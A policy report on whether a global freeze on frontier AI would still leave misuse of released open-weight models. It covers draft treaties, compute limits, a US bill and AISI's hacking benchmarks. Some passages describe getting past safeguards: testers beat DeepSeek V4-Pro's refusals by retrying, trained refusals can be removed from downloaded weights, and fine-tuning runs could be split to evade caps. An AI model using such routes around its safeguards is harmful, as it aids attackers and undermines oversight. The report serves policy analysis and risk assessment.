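# Would a freeze on frontier AI still leave misuse of open-weight and older models?

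## What a freeze on frontier AI would cover, and why released models are the hard case

A freeze on frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, would be a binding international limit that stops anyone from training models more capable than today's. No such limit exists. People who want one mostly fear losing control of AI systems much smarter than humans. Some also argue that a freeze would prevent other kinds of AI catastrophe, because all of them would require AI more powerful than anything built so far.

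If growing capability is the common ingredient in AI's large-scale risks, then stopping that growth would address them all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four courses that governments might take. Under a global halt, they rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war between great powers as "Low", and the risk of a lasting authoritarian regime as "Mid". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to build the means to halt AI development. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly attributes the large-scale risks, including wide-scale cyberattacks by malicious people, to "advanced AI", which it defines as AI much more powerful than today's.

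The objection is that misuse may not require superintelligence. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network or grow a dangerous virus needs only a model that can help with the steps they cannot manage alone, and they may already have one on their hard drive. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece hostile to any pause, argues that the "pausers" are "already too late" because Chinese hackers have used a program of this kind against Taiwanese government websites. That use was far from catastrophic, so the example is weaker evidence than the piece suggests.

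In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for alarm to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A worldwide ban, which they call a "cultural plateau", would make the first premise false, so the argument would fail. In a published reply, Vredenburgh doubts that reaching a plateau would end the danger. The reply borrows a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, which arrive as one abrupt event, and accumulative ones, in which many AI systems in wide use slowly weaken institutions until some shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to the financial crisis, in which banks ran down their cash reserves for decades and nothing broke until a tipping point. The reply is about AI spread through the economy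 rather than about criminals, but in both cases a ban on stronger AI does nothing by itself about the AI that people already have.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under a halt as "Low" rather than zero. They present the ratings as their own analysis and list "not a complete strategy" among a halt's drawbacks. They rate misuse "High" only for the scenario in which governments mostly leave companies alone, because they expect developers would then publish highly capable models. The "Low" rating therefore seems to depend on keeping future models out of circulation. They mostly ask questions about the models already in circulation, including how far open models already have worrying capabilities and how much spread would make a halt unworkable.

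### From training run to downloadable file

Most of today's AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because so many chips are hard to hide, proposals for a freeze tend to set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run would be banned or monitored. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic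 operation.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training trains this model further to make it useful. Developers show it good answers to imitate, or reward it for outputs they like, and in the same stage they train it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is the form of post-training that outsiders can also apply if they have the weights. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions, and it needs far less hardware than the original training.

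The split between these stages matters for a freeze because progress no longer comes only from the first. The *International AI Safety Report* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at inference, where a model works through a problem at length before answering. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot surpass the best existing model, but it can bring weaker models closer to that level at little cost.

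Everything the model has learned ends up in the weights, and the weights are a file. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates the matter, since most developers keep the training data and much of the code to themselves. With a closed model the developer holds on to the file and lets people use the model only through its own service. Sub-frontier models are simply those less capable than the current best, and they may be open or closed. A two-year-old closed model is sub-frontier, and so is nearly everything that people can download: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, put the leading open-weight ones four to seven months behind the closed frontier on hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

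For a freeze, whether a model is open or closed matters more than its age. The developer of an old closed model can keep guarding it or switch it off, and a government can order either. Theft is the exception, because a thief with the weights has everything that someone who downloads an open model has. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

### What publishing the weights gives away

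Suppose someone asks a closed model, through the developer's website, for help writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If the model answers anyway, a second filter may catch the answer, and monitoring may flag the account so that staff can ban it. When someone finds a way around all these safeguards, the developer can fix the service for every user at once or withdraw the model. None of the safeguards is dependable, and people still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. But the developer has several chances to stop them and can learn from the failures.

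Suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model. The filters, the monitoring and the power to ban users were parts of the service, so they do not come with the file. Only the trained refusals do, because they are in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train them out. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals without any retraining, by trying again a few times.

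The safeguard that holds up best after a model's release is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which this resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Developers have to do this before release, so it can't prevent misuse of models they have already published.

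No one can recall a model once its weights are released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users but does little to stop someone who kept a copy or knows where to find one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They also have little faith in licences, since Meta's terms forbade military use and its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Some users download more than once, so the number of separate holders must be lower, but it is still far more than inspectors could visit.

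A treaty could still restrict some published models, because the largest need expensive chips to run and governments can track chips. Barnett and Scher want a halt to cover the deployment of dangerous AI as well as its development. Such a rule might work on a model that needs a rack of servers, but it would be almost useless against one that runs on a laptop.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A model's willingness to answer a dangerous question is little evidence of added risk if people could find the same answer in a library. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. They usually give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare the results. Two studies from early 2024 did this for the planning of biological attacks and found no significant gain from the models of that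 time. Today's models are far stronger, so these results are dated, but the method is still sound.

Marginal risk applies the same thought to society as a whole: it is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. The framework that most later work draws on comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who adapted it from computer security. They ask anyone who warns of a misuse to do six things:

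1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without them;
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily defences could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies, on dangers ranging from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that these six studies were not necessarily wrong, but were insufficient on their own to show that open models had raised the risk.

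They reached different conclusions about marginal risk in their two worked examples. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. They judged the risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Open models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce, many of the models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and people were already being harmed. Even if future models had robust safeguards, they wrote, "already-released models will continue to be misused". The same objection applies to a freeze, although they were writing about a harm that is cruel and widespread but does not kill millions.

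Kapoor and colleagues built the framework to judge releases, so applying it to a freeze takes some care. A developer who asks what one more open model would add can truthfully answer "very little" if ten similar ones are already out, and the next developer can say the same. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases of this kind can add up to a large one. Judging a freeze requires two other comparisons. To see what misuse it prevents, we can compare a world where AI keeps advancing with one where it stops. To see what misuse remains, we can compare the world where it stops with one that has none of these models. A freeze could prevent a great deal of misuse and still leave a great deal, so the claim that it blocks every route depends on the second comparison.

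### Three questions about what a freeze leaves

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the answers to three questions, which may differ from one kind of misuse to another.

- Is the dangerous capability already out, in models that people can download?
- If not, would it get there under a freeze?
- Would the resulting harm be catastrophic, or of a kind that societies already absorb?

A released model adds to the danger only if it gives attackers real help with the step that now holds them back. Some information about viruses or the ability to write some malicious code is not enough. If no released model gives that help, a freeze might still come in time.

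Capabilities can spread even after the training of stronger models has stopped. People could keep fine-tuning the models they have, building better software around them and spending more on inference. Most downloadable models are also still some way below the frontier, so unless the freeze also restricts publication, developers of open-weight models could keep training until they match today's closed ones.

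Public debate tends to overlook how severe the remaining misuse would be. Cappelen and colleagues use "catastrophe" for cases in which AI systems kill millions of people or more, and the same threshold works for cases in which people use AI as a weapon. Fraud and computer break-ins are costly, sometimes ruinous, but societies have long lived with both. If a freeze left only more of those, its defenders could concede the objection and keep most of their claim, but they could not do so if it left usable instructions for causing a pandemic. Vredenburgh raises an intermediate worry, that harms which are bearable one at a time might wear down the institutions that make them bearable. This possibility is hard to test or rule out.

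The effects of a freeze are even harder to test, because nobody has run one. Barnett and Scher concede that history offers "no perfect" analogies. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapon, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but such bans have often dealt with technologies of modest short-term benefit, whereas AI is likely to be very useful right up to the point where development would have to stop. The hardware for dangerous AI work also has many innocent uses. Evidence of current misuse is incomplete too, since developers can't see what people do with downloaded models on their own machines, and criminals have no reason to report it. Özcan and colleagues point out that the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety when capabilities are rising this fast. Researchers can measure what today's models do in tests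 and what people manage with them in trials, and they can count the attacks that come to light, but they have to infer how those measurements would change if developers stopped training stronger models.

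## What draft agreements and bills say about models already released

Nobody has negotiated a freeze, but several people have drafted possible terms. Their drafts are the best available evidence of what a freeze would cover, and they differ considerably. One would let everyone run existing models, while another, read literally, would make it a crime to keep some of them.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They wrote it as a treaty led by the United States and China, with a commentary after each article. They call the numbers in it their best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

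### The limits in the 2025 draft

The treaty's central rule limits how much computation may go into training a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would first have to submit all its code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without reporting it.

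The draft's ceiling would make it illegal to train some existing open-weight models again, including China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. They deliberately set it below the state of the art to leave a margin for better algorithms. They would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The low ceiling would help against misuse because it would stop developers of open-weight models from reaching today's closed frontier by using more computation, unless they found methods that needed much less.

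The draft counts any further training of existing models as post-training and would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Smaller runs fall under the general rule, which requires approval above 10²² FLOP and nothing below that. The articles state these limits per run and do not explain how to count a series of short runs on the same model, so a fine-tuner could try to stay legal by splitting the training into shorter runs. The technical body could presumably close that gap, at least for people whose chips it could monitor.

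To make the limits enforceable, governments would have 120 days to gather AI chips into declared sites open to inspection. Outside those sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that the draft uses as a unit for measuring other chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the drafters expect the rule not to affect hobbyists. The drafters doubt the limit could be much lower. They write that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and below 100 the search might become quite difficult.

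The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let people do more with the same chips. The restrictions cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading one training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. The draft's definition of frontier methods does not cover prompting, which changes a model's instructions but not its weights. The draft also permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. This makes sense for medicine, but it also means that inspectors would notice a specialised biology model only if its training run passed 10²² FLOP.

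### What 16 chips can do

The 16-chip limit decides how much people could do with a released model out of the inspectors' sight, and the draft contains most of the figures needed to work it out. The drafters assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and reach half their top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing 10²² by that speed gives roughly 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The time grows in proportion to the computation:

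| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this point | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training of older models banned above this point | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training banned above this point | 2 years |

The ban on large new models would therefore be fairly hard to evade. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach the training ceiling, and the resulting model would have used a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's computation. The limit on post-training is much easier to evade. The same person could legally fine-tune a downloaded model for a week, then continue illegally and reach the threshold for an outright ban after about ten weeks. The drafters believe it is feasible to prevent "large modifications" to released models, but ten weeks of fine-tuning on half a million dollars' worth of chips would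 stay within that threshold. Fine-tuning experiments could test whether that much work would make a model much more dangerous.

Memory is the main constraint on inference, because a model's weights have to fit on the chips for it to answer at a useful speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, so one such model would fit, with about 280 gigabytes left for the data it handles while working. Many other open models are far smaller. At one byte per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes 120 gigabytes, which fits on two chips.

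The drafters mention that the threshold might have to drop to eight chips. That would cut the permitted memory to 640 gigabytes, too little for a one-terabyte model in its published form. But people can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, which usually lowers its quality somewhat, and at half its size, the model would fit.

Someone could misuse a model on chips rented at a declared site. Inspectors there would be looking for prohibited training, and the draft treats running an existing model as a legitimate use. It suggests connecting chips with slow cables, which make training impractical but still allow inference, so a customer could have an open-weight model write malware.

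### The claim about misuse and the concession

The drafters write that, besides keeping AI under human control, a halt would be "an effective tool for addressing many other risks", including the "misuse of powerful AIs". But they concede in the notes to the article on training that many existing models will already be public when the agreement starts, and that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them".

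Both statements can be true only if the models already in circulation are too weak for catastrophic misuse. The drafters assume this. They want governments to act early because the draft mainly controls training, and once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too. But they offer little support for the assumption, and that support concerns a different danger. They write that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to speed up the creation of superintelligence by running. A model that couldn't do that could still greatly help someone break into a water company.

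Barnett, who helped draft a proposed freeze, explicitly assumes in *The Closing Window* that people could go on running existing systems under a freeze, "since these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". The paper uses that phrase broadly, to include models that someone could modify until they caused catastrophic harm. If such a model existed, Barnett argues, governments would have to watch for forbidden uses, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models, even on small clusters. It could become "effectively impossible" to stop people running a released model that fits on an unmonitored cluster, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit. Governments could not rely on deletion either, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, even when the developer never published the weights. So the paper makes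 a fairly full argument that a freeze could come too late for released models.

The concession also covers more capable models the later a treaty is signed. The drafters were willing to leave alone the open-weight models of 2025. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to leave alone whatever developers had published by then, and the UK's AI Security Institute already estimates that the leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models at hacking. The articles on training, chips and research also don't ban publishing weights, so a company could respect every threshold in them and still publish the weights of a closed model it had trained before the agreement began.

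Elsewhere, the drafters treat misuse as a problem that a halt would not solve. They list it among the problems that world leaders would want years to work on during the halt, and they include "strong misuse and proliferation controls" among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. They also doubt that society can rely on defending itself, because some attacks, such as those using biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. If they are right, a freeze would need to begin before open-weight models could help much with such an attack.

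### The Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting large training runs by controlling the chips they depend on. They include cyberattacks and faster development of biological and chemical weapons among the dangers. They think most AI governance focuses on how people use models and neglects the hardware behind them, so they want governments to step in before a dangerous model exists, which would do little about models people have already downloaded.

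Al Ramiah and colleagues' approach could leave open-weight developers more room than the 2025 draft does. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, as an example of a ceiling from existing regulatory proposals. Under that ceiling, a developer could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, using better methods, and publish it. Al Ramiah and colleagues know that better methods make a fixed threshold less effective, and they suggest that experts revise it regularly. The experts could lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than earlier ones had needed. But someone would first have to train that model, and if it was open-weight, its weights might be public before the experts met.

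The proposal's hardware measures could in principle restrict the use of models that have already been released. Besides caps on computation, its list of mechanisms includes offline licensing and "model locking", and it also describes hardware changes that would restrict the deployment of models. If chips could run only approved models, a downloaded copy of an unapproved one would be useless on them. But the researchers acknowledge that not all their mechanisms are ready, particularly those that require changes to hardware. A lock would also work only on chips built or altered to carry it, so owners of unmodified chips could still run any model they chose.

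### A bill that bans possession

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill on advanced AI. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had set safety rules. The summary bases its limits on what a system can do and gives no compute threshold.

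For released models, the important part of the bill proposed by Casar and Sanders is its list of warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, reports that it lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. The list includes the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

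Read literally, the list seems to cover models that people already have. In their press release, which Reason quotes against them, the sponsors say that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, some current models have at least two of the six characteristics. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to anyone who kept a capable enough open-weight model on their own computer, as well as to the company that made it. This is the bill's most relevant feature for preventing misuse, although Reason presents it as a fault. Neither of the other proposals would forbid people to keep a model they had already downloaded.

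It is unclear how far the sponsors intend this. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems. Sanders and Casar's summary describes a gentler approach, in which the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. That could work for a closed model, but not for open-weight copies that people had already saved. The word "uplift" will also be hard to apply, because even a chatbot that explains school chemistry gives a would-be poisoner some help, and somebody would have to decide how much help to allow.

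The ban on deployment probably covers publishing weights, though the sponsors' summary does not state this explicitly. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill on advanced AI defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, according to the text on congress.wiki.

The sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Abroad, the bill would only commit the United States to seek agreements and use tools such as export controls, so a Chinese developer could keep publishing models that Americans were forbidden to own. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, although leading AI executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had also been calling for more government oversight. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill"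 for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A narrower bill might win some Republican votes, but it would presumably drop the characteristics that concern weapons and hacking, which matter most for misuse.

### What each proposal covers

| | Draft agreement (2025) | Pause Button (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
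| Existing weights | People may keep and use them | Outside the main target; locked chips might refuse some | Possession banned if the system shows a listed characteristic |
| Training below the ceiling | Approval needed from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP; free below that | Allowed, though experts could lower the ceiling | No ceiling in the summary; banned if the system shows a listed characteristic |
| Post-training | Banned above 10²³ FLOP for older models; approval needed above 10²² | Hardware caps might catch large runs | Banned if the system shows a listed characteristic |
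| Inference | Allowed | Outside the main target; locked chips might restrict it | Deployment banned, even inside a company, if the system shows a listed characteristic |
| Publication of weights | No ban in the articles on training, chips and research | Relies on stopping the training first | Probably covered as deployment |

The proposals with a detailed method for checking compliance leave most inference unrestricted. Inspectors can check compliance with a treaty that limits chips and large training runs by counting the chips and looking for signs of such runs. The US bill goes furthest against misuse on paper, but enforcing it fully would require finding out what people keep on their own computers.

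### Compliance and enforcement

None of these texts can show whether anyone would obey them. The 2025 agreement's drafters say the arms treaties they cite are evidence that states can adopt such measures, but not that the measures will work. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

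Barnett describes several ways a freeze could fail even at its main task. Smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. Governments that see a ban coming might stockpile chips beforehand, and some may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Each of these would make it easier to train a new and more dangerous model in secret, which would weaken the freeze against future misuse but make no difference to models already released. Barnett rates most of the hardware problems as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible.

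Enforcing rules against people who misuse released models is also different from enforcing a treaty against governments, which have territory, budgets and something to lose from sanctions. A criminal with a downloaded model has not agreed to any treaty and is probably already breaking several laws. A ban on possession would probably persuade companies, universities and hosting sites to delete their copies, but it would do much less to deter someone already planning to release a virus.

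To reach that person, a government would have to monitor private computers. The drafters consider this for a scenario in which algorithms improve until home computers become dangerous. They are unsure whether such monitoring would be possible, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

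## How soon open-weight models match the frontier: benchmark measurements

How much harm someone could do with a private copy of a model depends partly on how closely open-weight models follow the closed frontier. Researchers call this delay the diffusion lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. To measure it, they give many models the same test, take the best open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. If an open-weight model scores 60% in June, and the first closed model to do so came out in January, the lag is five months.

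The calculation gives the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match, so it doesn't directly show when open-weight models will match today's closed ones. Estimates of this lag for 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months, and much of that spread comes from the choice of test and the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched OpenAI's GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed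 model for a while in 2024.

In its May 2026 update, which covered January to May of that year, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. Those two numbers don't fit together very well, because Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Most of the mismatch comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. The scores are uncertain, so its researchers recalculate them many times from random resamples of the benchmark data. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, they count it as caught up, even though it is probably somewhat weaker. When they required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

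The last month or so may arise because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. The frontier had reached 150.0 by August 2025 and 153.5 by November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Even under the strict rule, Epoch AI would measure the lag from just before the November jump, five months before Kimi K2.6. A straight line between the two closed-model scores passes 151.6 in late September, which makes the lag seven months.

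Six months is the better estimate of how long an open-weight model takes to match the frontier, but four months is more useful to a government that wants to know how soon one might plausibly match it.

Other general comparisons give lags closer to the longer figure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a statistical method that jointly estimates task difficulty and model ability. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is a useful rough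 check because many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, though the comparison also includes closed Chinese models.

### Hacking

Several groups have measured the lag for hacking separately. AISI published its first comparison in July 2026, using 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert. Every model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write.)

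GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI's other, much longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

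AISI bases its estimate of four to seven months on these results. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months, so it seemed to be narrowing. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to break into the next machine or because it can't sustain a long plan. This matters for misuse because an experienced hacker could do the planning and use the model for single steps, while a beginner would need the model to do both.

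The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Cost in AISI's tests | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The figures for short tasks cover only those that both models in the pair solved every time, so they compare the cost of the same work. The network figures don't, because V4-Pro got less far for its $1.19. AISI also ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose charges may differ. Even so, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which would make up for some of V4-Pro's failures.

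Two other measurements roughly agree with AISI's. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which again gives a lag of four months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on a separate index of hacking ability. The leading open-weight model on that index was by then Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The two teams used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag had grown since July.

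A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model Moonshot launched in July. On The Last Ones, a test that simulates a multi-step cyberattack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

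The testers also used ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top US models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the flaws, whereas the US models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off some of the US models' safeguards, so the public versions would help an attacker less than these scores suggest.

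The joint assessment doesn't give the gap in months, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a rough guess. In that report, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, scored 41% on the same benchmark. Kimi K3 had not matched that by July, so it was probably more than three months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one set of results and 24% in the other, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable.

Kimi K3 looked much stronger on general tests than on hacking. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Judging its hacking ability from that ranking would have led to a large overestimate.

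### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. When AISI published its comparison in July, it did not know whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model as soon as people could download it. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with better defences, and found the two about equal. Neither could finish AISI's hardest network. The lag was therefore about four months measured to Kimi's launch, or five measured to the release of its weights. AISI concluded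 that the gap "has broadly held", which means that downloadable models have been improving about as fast as closed ones.

Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, without training a new base model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Three months of the kind of work that the 2025 draft treaty would cap therefore took an open-weight model from well behind the US leaders to the level of June's frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights; if so, the model still kept plenty of hacking skill.

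The price advantage has also lasted. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. These prices are for Moonshot's own service. People who run the weights themselves pay for hardware instead.

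Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Even at half a byte each, they would slightly exceed that memory.

The lag is longer for people with ordinary computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

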